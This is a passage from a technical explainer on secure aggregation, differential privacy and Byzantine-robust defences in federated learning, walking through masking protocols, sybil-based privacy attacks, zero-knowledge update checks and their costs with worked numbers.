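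A mask has to be as long as the update, and exchanging one with every other client would take far too much data. Each pair of clients therefore agrees on a short seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to expand it into the same long mask. To agree on the seed, each client creates a private key and a matching public key, and the server relays the public keys. Each client in a pair combines its own private key with the other's public key. Both get the same seed, but the server cannot compute it because it sees only the public keys.

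### When a client vanishes

Suppose client 2 loses its connection before sending its masked value. The server has 17 and −3, which add up to 14, but the correct sum for clients 1 and 3 is 10. The masks these clients share with client 2, +10 and −6, no longer cancel. The server needs client 2's private key to compute those masks and remove them.

Each client therefore splits its private key into shares beforehand and gives one to every other client. The method, Shamir's secret sharing, stores the secret as a curve's height at x = 0 and uses other points on the curve as shares. To let any two of three clients recover the number 8, a client can draw the line 8 + 5x and hand out its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 13, 18 and 23. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the secret. One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because some line connects it to any height at x = 0. By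 choosing the curve's degree, a client can set the threshold t, the number of shares needed, to any value.

This recovery can expose a client that was only slow. If client 2's masked value, 1, arrives after the server has rebuilt that client's key, the server can compute 1 + 10 − 6 = 5 and learn the client's value. A dishonest server could do the same by falsely reporting that the client had dropped out.

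Bonawitz and colleagues solved this with a second mask. Each client also adds a private mask, made from a seed of its own, and hands out shares of that seed too. Suppose that the private masks are 20, 30 and 50, so the clients send 37, 31 and 47. For each client, the others then give the server one of two things:

- If the client reported, they send their shares of its private seed.
- If it vanished, they send their shares of its private key.

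An honest client never helps the server remove both the private mask and the shared masks of the same client. If client 2 drops out, the server adds 37 and 47, subtracts the private masks 20 and 50, and then removes the leftover shared masks, +10 and −6, to get the correct total of 10. If client 2's 31 arrives late, the server can remove the shared masks to get 35, but not the private mask of 30.

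A dishonest server could collect both kinds of share by telling half of the clients that client 2 had vanished and the other half that it had reported. If all the clients are honest, requiring shares from more than half of them to recover either secret prevents this. With 1,000 clients, the threshold is then 501, and the protocol can survive 499 dropouts. If up to 333 clients may be colluding with the server, the threshold rises to 667, and the protocol can survive only 333 dropouts. To guard against a dishonest server, clients also sign the list of those who reported and check one another's signatures before revealing any shares.

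### What it costs

With 1,024 clients and an update of about a million 16-bit numbers, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the extra data comes from the masked values, because each one needs as much space as the sum, and the sum of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits can take 26 bits. Keys and shares account for the rest.

Computation is a bigger problem for the server. In tests by Bonawitz and colleagues with 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, a client needed about 1.7 seconds per round. The server needed 4.9 seconds if no clients dropped out, 181 seconds if 10% did and 414 seconds if 30% did. For every client that drops out, the server has to regenerate the masks that client shared with each of the clients that reported. With 300 dropouts and 700 survivors, that makes 210,000 masks, each as long as the model.

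Pairwise masking takes little work for ten hospitals, which form only 45 pairs, but a round of 6,500 phones has about 21 million. SecAgg+, a later version, reduces the work by having each client share masks with only a small random group of others. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding pairwise masks as the main bottleneck, and its protocol instead recovers the surviving clients' combined mask directly.

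In *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), each client splits its whole update into Shamir shares instead of masking it, and sends the shares, encrypted, to a small committee of other clients. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the total to the server. The server can recover the sum of the updates from these totals because adding Shamir shares also adds the values they hide. For example, if one client hides 8 in the line 8 + 5x and another hides 2 in 2 + 3x, the sums of their shares lie on 10 + 8x, which hides 10.

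The DisAgg paper compares DisAgg with OPA, which it describes as the best earlier protocol, for 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters. The table gives the seconds per round.

| Stage | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Client communication | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Client computation | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Committee communication | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Committee computation | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Server computation | 211.2 | 8.9 |
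| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

DisAgg was 4.56 times as fast, mainly because the server did much less work. Mehmood and colleagues measured computation on a server-grade machine and estimated communication from assumed 5G speeds, so results on real phones may differ.

The saving puts a heavier load on the committee members. With a million clients and a million parameters, the fastest configuration would have each member download more than 12 gigabytes in one round, compared with about 32 megabytes under OPA. A larger committee could reduce this to 269 megabytes while keeping DisAgg three times as fast, but that is still a lot for a phone. The members also contribute no update in that round. The basic protocol trusts the server to pick the committee at random, but a dishonest server could choose members it controls.

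### A server that invents clients

Secure aggregation protects client 2's value only if the server does not know the other two clients' values. If clients 1 and 3 are sybils that the server controls, it knows that they sent 3 and 7. It can then subtract 10 from the total of 15 and learn that client 2 sent 5, even though the masks work as intended.

Bonawitz and colleagues recognised one form of this attack, in which the server simulates all the other clients. They proposed a public registry where each client records a key for signing messages, so that the server cannot impersonate real users. But a registry cannot prevent the server from adding its own devices unless someone independent checks who holds each key.

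Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) simulated the attack in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* and reconstructed both images and text. The server picks one real client, fills the rest of the round with sybils that send zeros, and sends out a model with weights altered to make the client's data easier to extract. The server can behave honestly in nearly every round, so it still gets a useful model and is unlikely to arouse suspicion.

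The number of sybils needed depends on the size of the round, which the server also controls. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once added 189 devices of their own to Gboard's training for a research project. That would be enough to surround one phone in a round of 190, but not in a round of 6,500. A small group of employees might also be able to carry out the attack without the company's involvement, because two or three people can often approve a change to a company's code.

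A server can also learn individual clients' updates from the sum without using sybils. Guo and colleagues describe LOKI, an attack in which the server sends each client a slightly different model so that each client's gradients end up in a different part of the sum. Clients could detect this by comparing hashes of the models they receive, if they can do so over a channel the server does not control.

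Secure aggregation protects clients from a server that follows the rules but examines everything it receives, and from anyone who later steals the server's records. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that clients must trust either the server or a third party that checks its behaviour, but it goes too far in concluding that secure aggregation is unnecessary. Credentials from an independent issuer would help against a dishonest server, as would choosing clients by a method the server cannot influence.

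### Noise and the guarantee it gives

Even a correctly computed sum of updates can reveal someone's identity. If only one person in a round types a particular surname, the sum shows that somebody typed it, and the surname may be enough to identify them. The finished model can also memorise rare text. Differential privacy limits both risks by making the result nearly the same whether or not a given client took part.

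Let D be the data of all the clients and D′ the same data without one client. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private at the level of clients if, for every set A of possible results,

Pr[result from D is in A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from D′ is in A] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether the client took part or what its data were. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, usually well below one divided by the number of clients. Mehmood and colleagues give the same definition for datasets that differ in one record, which protects a single message or patient but not everything a client holds.

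FedAvg needs three changes to meet this definition:

1. Each client shortens its update to a maximum length S, as in the defence against poisoning.
2. The server adds up the updates with equal weights and adds random noise to every parameter of the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation zS, where z is called the noise multiplier.
3. The server divides the noisy sum by the planned number of clients, n, and adds the result to the model.

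Clipping and equal weights both matter because noise can hide a client only if that client's effect on the sum is bounded.

Each round reveals a little more, so someone has to keep an account of the total. A convenient measure of privacy loss is ρ, from a version of the definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. One round costs a client 1/(2z²), and the costs add up. For a client that takes part in r rounds,

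ρ = r/(2z²) and ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

A client loses no additional privacy in rounds it misses, because those rounds depend on its data only through models that the server has already released. But r must be the largest number of rounds that any client may join, not the average.

For example, with r = 3 and z = 1.73, ρ is 0.5, and ε is 6.6 for δ = 10⁻⁸. Some result could therefore be about 700 times as likely with the client as without it. The formula gives an upper limit for the worst case, and real attackers usually learn much less, but the guarantee is far from absolute.

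In February 2022, Google announced a deployed example, a Spanish next-word model for Gboard with ρ = 0.81. By the formula above, ε is about 9.4 for δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days with 6,500 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours. Google used a variant that adds related noise in successive rounds, so much of it cancels over time.

That variant also avoids assuming that clients are sampled at random, a common shortcut in privacy accounting. If the server secretly picks a random 1% of the clients for each round, an outsider cannot be sure who took part, so the privacy loss is smaller. But only some phones are available at any given hour, so the server cannot guarantee that its sample is random.

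### Who adds the noise

In the scheme above, clients must trust the server to add the noise. With local differential privacy, each client adds noise of zS to its own update before sending it, so it does not need to trust anyone. The noise in the sum grows with the square root of the number of clients. For 6,500 phones, it is 81 times as large as the noise a trusted server would add.

Distributed differential privacy uses secure aggregation as a compromise between fully noising each update locally and trusting the server to add the noise. Each of the n clients adds noise with standard deviation zS/√n, where S is the clipping bound and z is the noise multiplier. The noise in the sum then has standard deviation zS, the same as with a trusted server. Since the server sees only the sum, each client has the full protection as long as the others add their shares of the noise.

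Sybils created by the server don't add their share of the noise. If the server groups one phone with 6,499 sybils, the total contains only that phone's noise, which is 1/81 of the intended amount, and that round's ρ is 6,500 times as large as it should be. This is why Boenisch and colleagues could reconstruct data even with secure aggregation and noise in place. They recommend that a client take part only if it trusts the server or adds enough noise itself.

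They also found that the same noise does not protect all data equally. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, but an attacker can read an example from the part for a single unit. If most of a client's gradient is in one unit, the noise there is relatively small, and the attacker can recover the example more clearly.

### Why small and varied groups lose more accuracy

The noise in the sum does not depend on the number of clients, so its effect on the average shrinks as more clients take part. The table compares ten hospitals with a large group of phones under the same guarantee, ρ = 0.5. The hospitals train a network the size of the Brazilian one, and the phones train a keyboard model.

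| | Ten hospitals | 6,500 phones |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per client | 100 | at most 3 |
| Noise multiplier z | 10 | 1.7 |
| Noise per parameter in the average | S | 0.00027S |
| Parameters | 700 | 10 million |
| Total length of the noise | 26S | 0.84S |

Clipping limits the average update to a length of at most S, so the noise in each round of the hospitals' model is at least 26 times as long as the useful change. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, but over 100 rounds it would still move the model about 265S, while the updates could move it at most 100S. The phones' model has 14,000 times as many parameters, yet its noise is shorter than S.

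Hospitals can train a more accurate model by protecting individual patients instead of whole hospitals. They clip the gradient of each patient's record and add enough noise to hide any one patient. The useful signal then comes from thousands of records instead of ten updates. This no longer hides facts about a hospital as a whole, such as an unusually high death rate, but patients are usually the ones who need protection.

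Differing data reduce accuracy further, because clipping affects unusual clients most. Suppose that seven hospitals have their optimum at 0 and three at 1, all with the same curvature, so the best shared model is 0.3. If each hospital covers 65% of the distance to its optimum in a round, FedAvg without clipping settles at 0.3. With updates clipped to S = 0.1, the model settles at 0.07, because the three hospitals' long updates are cut to 0.1 and the other seven can balance them with short updates that clipping leaves unchanged.

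Raising S to 0.65 would remove this bias but make the noise 6.5 times as large. When clients have similar data, their updates are more alike in length, so a small S does less harm. More local steps make S harder to choose, because they lengthen the updates of clients whose optimum is far away. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* also lists differential privacy among the defences that non-IID data undermine.

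Even without clipping, the noise that hides one person's data also makes it hard to learn from a small group. If only one phone in a round has text in a certain dialect, it can change the sum by at most S, while the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 1.7S. A hundred such phones could change the sum by up to 100S, which would stand out clearly from the noise if the change were concentrated in a few parameters. Users with unusual data can therefore lose more accuracy than average.

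## Catching bad updates that the server is not allowed to see

Secure aggregation hides malicious updates as well as honest ones. In the earlier example, nine clients sent +0.1 and an attacker sent −100.9, so the sum was −100. A server that sees only this sum can detect that something is wrong but not which client to exclude, because ten clients sending −10 each would have produced the same total. It cannot clip the large update either, because a masked value looks random whatever its true size.

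Most of the defences described so far need to see individual updates. Krum uses the distance between every pair of updates, the median uses all n values of each parameter, and FoolsGold uses each client's history. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold assuming that secure aggregation was off. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) explains that running such rules on hidden updates would require general-purpose secure computation among all the clients, which is too resource-intensive to be practical.

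A few defences need only the sum of the clients' updates, so they work with unmodified secure aggregation, as Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *EIFFeL*. For example, the server can apply only the largest changes in the sum, or train several models on random subsets of clients and combine their predictions by vote. Judging individual clients requires additional mechanisms.

### Proving that an update is small

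Clipping is the easiest defence to keep when the server cannot see individual updates, because it applies to each update separately. In RoFL, each client sends a commitment to every parameter of its update, which hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the values are within a limit and reveals nothing else about them.

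A client commits to a number w by computing gʷhʳ, where g and h are public and r is the client's mask. Multiplying commitments adds the exponents, so the server can combine commitments to 3, 5 and 7 into a commitment to 15 without opening any of them. Once it has the sum of the masks, it can remove the power of h and find the total by search, which is quick because the total is fairly small.

Limiting the length of an update takes extra care because the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, 10² becomes 0. A client could therefore send 10 in every parameter and still prove that the squares add up to 0. To prevent this, RoFL also makes the client prove that each parameter is small.

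The proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a fast computer took 157 seconds to create them and a weaker one took 514 seconds. The client uploaded 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server needed about 20 seconds per client to check the proofs.

If the limit applies to each parameter separately, the server can check a random sample of parameters, chosen after the clients have committed to their updates. If at least 0.5% of the parameters in a malicious update break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses the violation less than once in 100 million times. Sampling cut the client's time from 154 seconds to 9. However, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) object in *ACORN* to spot checks in a similar protocol, because an attacker can corrupt a model by making a large change to only one or a few parameters.

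ACORN reduces the upload by having the client make a single 256-bit commitment to its whole update. The table shows how much data each client transfers with 262,144 parameters and 1,000 clients, up to 5% of them malicious. The figures come from Bell and colleagues, who extrapolated the one for EIFFeL.

| Protocol | Data per client | What the server can do about an invalid update |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.7 MB | inspect and remove it |
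| Secure aggregation alone | 1.0 MB | nothing |
| RoFL | over 51 MB | abandon the round |
| ACORN-detect | 1.0 MB | abandon the round |
| ACORN-robust | 1.4 MB | remove it |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB | remove it |

Abandoning the round keeps the model safe but lets an attacker stop the training. If 1% of phones always cheat, 63% of rounds with 100 phones will include at least one of them and fail.

### Removing the cheats

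EIFFeL has the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into Shamir shares, like those in secure aggregation, and gives every other client a share of each. The other clients check their shares and report to the server, which can correct for false reports as long as fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. The clients then add up only their shares of the valid updates, and the server recovers the sum.

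The server can choose any test that compares an update with public values. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four, including one that checks whether an update is close to an update the server computes from clean data. EIFFeL could therefore run a yes-or-no version of FLTrust's test, but not Krum or FoolsGold, which compare clients with one another.

A round with 100 clients took 2.4 seconds when each update contained 1,000 numbers. With 10,000 numbers, it took 20.5 seconds and each client transferred 132 megabytes. Real networks are larger, so the researchers compressed the updates. Compressing a CIFAR-10 network's 273,000 parameters into 10,000 numbers lowered its accuracy by about 7%. Ten hospitals training the 700-parameter Brazilian network would need no compression and could tolerate two malicious members.

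ACORN-robust removes cheating clients with much less traffic. Each pair of clients that share a mask must send the server identical commitments to it, so if one of the two is honest, a mismatch exposes the other. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that with 1,000 clients, this takes 9 to 13 exchanges with the server. In Armadillo's own protocol, clients encrypt their updates with short keys, and a small committee of clients helps the server recover only the sum of the keys, which unlocks only the sum of the updates. This takes three exchanges for any number of clients. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust, but the whole process is up to 8.9 times as fast.

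These savings depend on trusting the server more. EIFFeL protects updates even from a server that breaks the protocol, while the privacy proofs for ACORN-robust and Armadillo assume that the server follows it. RoFL and ACORN-detect also claim protection from a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues argue that nobody has proved this for the versions that check updates.

### What a size limit cannot catch

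A valid proof shows only that an update is small, so small malicious updates can still pass. Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits with a limit of 1.5 times the median update length and one attacker among 30 clients in every round. An attack meant to make the model classify ordinary sevens as ones stayed below a 10% success rate. An attack on the rarer European-style sevens reached 50% after 75 rounds. With eight attackers per round, the attack on ordinary sevens also exceeded 50%.

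Deshmukh (2024) argues in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that sybils could exploit both weaknesses. An adversary with many identities can take part in most rounds, which makes attacks on rare inputs practical. The adversary can also replace one huge update with many small ones that all pass the check.

Deshmukh's other proposed attack targets the limit itself, which RoFL can set from the median of the update lengths that clients report, without checking them. If 30% of the clients are sybils that report enormous lengths, the overall median becomes the 71st percentile of the honest lengths, which loosens the limit somewhat. If more than half are sybils, they can set the limit as high as they like. As Deshmukh acknowledges, sybils would visibly damage the model through their numbers alone long before they controlled the median. Deshmukh implemented neither attack, but Lycklama's result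 with eight attackers supports the first.

Deshmukh suggests adding a FoolsGold-style comparison to RoFL, but that would require the server to see individual updates, which RoFL prevents. Checking credentials before a client joins is easier to combine with secure aggregation because it does not depend on what the client sends.

### Comparing hidden updates

A protocol called BREA runs Multi-Krum on secret shares, with a single server and the clients doing the work. For 250 clients and only 1,000 numbers each, a round would take about three minutes, judging by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison with EIFFeL. BREA also reveals the distance between every pair of updates, which discloses more than it might seem to. Suppose that the server controls two sybils, one sending all zeros and the other sending 1 in parameter j and zeros elsewhere. If their distances from an honest client's update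 are a and b, that client's value for parameter j is

(a² − b² + 1)/2

In a keyboard model, this could show whether the user typed a particular word.

Two servers can do the comparison with less computation if they do not collude. A client can split the number 3 into 40 and 63, which add up to 3 on a clock with 100 positions, and send one part to each server. Each part alone looks random, but each server can add the parts it holds, and the two can then combine only their totals. They can also exchange further messages to multiply hidden numbers, which lets them compute lengths and distances. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, checking the lengths takes a billion multiplications, while finding all the distances for Krum takes about 500 billion. For ten hospitals and 700 parameters, Krum needs only 31,500.

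ELSA (Rathee, 2023) divides the aggregation between two servers in separate trust domains. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also cite two systems that run distance-based rules on two servers. Both systems assume that the servers follow the protocol. Su, Bangalore and colleagues write in *SCIF* that if a server is malicious, ELSA and similar systems mainly protect privacy and do not ensure that the updates are valid.

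Finding a second operator is the harder problem. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider it unrealistic that a company such as Meta would find an independent partner willing to do half the work of training its model. People in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set this up even with an outside non-profit. A group of hospitals could more plausibly ask two of its members, or a university and a health agency, to run the servers.

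### Running the rule in an enclave

Trusted hardware avoids most of this cryptography. Clients encrypt their updates for a trusted execution environment, or enclave, where a program decrypts them, runs Krum, FoolsGold or any other rule, and releases only the result. Clients have to trust the program and the hardware, which has known weaknesses, instead of the server's operator.

Comparing updates takes more memory than averaging them. An average needs only a running total, which is 40 megabytes for a model with 10 million parameters. Krum has to keep all the updates, and 6,500 of them would take 260 gigabytes.

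Google's newer system for Gboard, which Daly and colleagues described in 2026, trains on encrypted data that phones upload. An attacker who controls a phone can upload false text but cannot write a model update directly. This prevents model poisoning, the stronger form of attack, but not backdoors made from false data, because an enclave cannot verify that a person typed a sentence.

### Comparing the sums of small groups

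As a compromise, the server can also divide the clients into groups of s, run secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages. This resembles bucketing, except that the server never sees the individual updates. Pairwise masking also takes less work, because a thousand clients form 499,500 pairs together but only 4,500 in groups of ten.

One attacker is enough to spoil a group. If a share p of the clients is malicious and the server forms the groups at random, a group is clean with probability (1 − p)ˢ. For the median to work, more than half of the groups must be clean, so on average

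p < 1 − 2^(−1/s)

Larger groups hide each client better but tolerate a smaller share of attackers. The limit is 29% for pairs, 6.7% for groups of ten and 0.7% for groups of 100.

Small groups also weaken privacy. A dishonest server needs only nine sybils to isolate a client in a group of ten. If the clients add noise for differential privacy, each group's sum needs as much noise as a single sum over all clients would need. With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, the noise in the overall average is therefore ten times as large. The groups must not overlap within a round, because subtracting the sum for clients 1 and 2 from the sum for clients 1, 2 and 3 reveals client 3's update.

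### Noise gives attackers room to hide

Robust rules work best when honest updates are alike, but privacy noise makes them differ. With local differential privacy, a client adds noise with standard deviation zS to each of the model's d parameters, so the noise has a total length of about

zS√d

For z = 1.7 and 10 million parameters, the noise is about 5,400S long, while the update it is added to is at most S long. An attacker can shift every parameter by one standard deviation, as in *A Little Is Enough*, and be no further from the honest average than an honest client is.

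Adding more clients does not solve this. Honest clients' noise partly cancels in an average, and with 6,500 phones its length falls to 67S, but the attackers' shifts do not cancel because they all point the same way. If 10% of the clients are malicious, the trimmed mean's robustness coefficient is 0.84, so its guarantee allows an error of √0.84 × 5,400S, or about 4,900S, however many phones take part. For the 700-parameter network, the same calculation gives 41S, still far longer than any honest update. These are worst cases, but they show how strongly the guarantee depends on the number of parameters.

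A trusted server can apply the aggregation rule first and add noise only to the result. The noise must be large enough to hide any change that one honest client can make to the result, and the size of that change depends on the rule. Suppose 500 clients send 0, another 500 send 1, and one more client can send either. That client changes the average by 1/1,001 but moves the median from 0 to 1, so the median needs about 1,000 times as much noise. A trimmed mean that drops 100 values at each end changes by only 1/801, so it needs little more noise than the average.

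### Limits with a trusted server

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, worked out how accurate a model can be when the system must tolerate Byzantine clients and also hide each client's entire contribution. Allouah and colleagues had already established a trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy for methods that protect single records. In the new lower bound, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below order

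(f/n)ζ² + (1 + f/n) · dζ² ln(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

where ζ² limits how much the honest clients' gradients differ at the optimum. The first term is the cost of tolerating attackers and appeared in the earlier bounds. The second is the cost of privacy, and it grows with the number of parameters.

With 6,500 phones, 1% of them malicious, ε close to 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the attackers add 0.01ζ² to the error, ignoring constant factors. Privacy adds 0.0003ζ² for a model with 700 parameters and 0.045ζ² for one with 100,000. Attackers increase the privacy term itself only slightly, because its factor of 1 + f/n is always below 1.5.

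Their algorithm, ByzULDP, comes within a constant and a factor of L/μ of this bound for losses that curve upwards in every direction, if the malicious clients are a fixed share of the total. Each client sends the momentum of its clipped gradients. The server moves every message towards the previous round's noisy result,

Mᵢ = βR̃ + (1 − β)vᵢ

where vᵢ is the client's momentum and R̃ is that earlier result. It then takes the trimmed mean of the Mᵢ and adds noise. Moving all the inputs of a trimmed mean by the same amount moves its output by that amount, so the server is in effect keeping a running average of noisy results, in which the noise from different rounds partly cancels. Without this step, the noise term in the guarantee for neural networks and other non-convex losses keeps growing as training goes on.

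The tests used 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, and each client had images from two classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy on MNIST with server momentum but no privacy noise.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden shifts | 83.3 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 21.6 |
| Honest average reversed | 87.1 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 84.8 |
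| Copies of one honest client | 85.9 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Honest average rescaled to do most harm | 89.2 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 87.1 |

Without privacy noise, centred clipping was best against all four attacks. Once the server added noise, the trimmed mean did best. Neither median reached a useful accuracy with the noise, as the example with 1,001 clients would suggest.

The proof covers easier conditions than these tests. It requires θ², the part of the clients' disagreement that grows with the overall gradient, to be at most 1/(600κ). With a quarter of the clients malicious, the trimmed mean's κ is 4.5, so θ² must be below 0.0004. ByzULDP also uses one gradient per client per round, so the proof does not cover FedAvg's local steps.

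ByzULDP cannot use secure aggregation because its server sees every update. CAFCOR, a method by Allouah and colleagues, removes the need for a trusted server by having clients add correlated noise to their own updates. Most of this noise cancels when the updates are summed. But with 6,500 phones, 65 of them malicious, and 100,000 parameters, the attackers multiply the privacy term in CAFCOR's guarantee by about 70, compared with 1.01 for ByzULDP, again ignoring constants. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with privacy noise, CAFCOR was also less accurate than ByzULDP using the trimmed mean.
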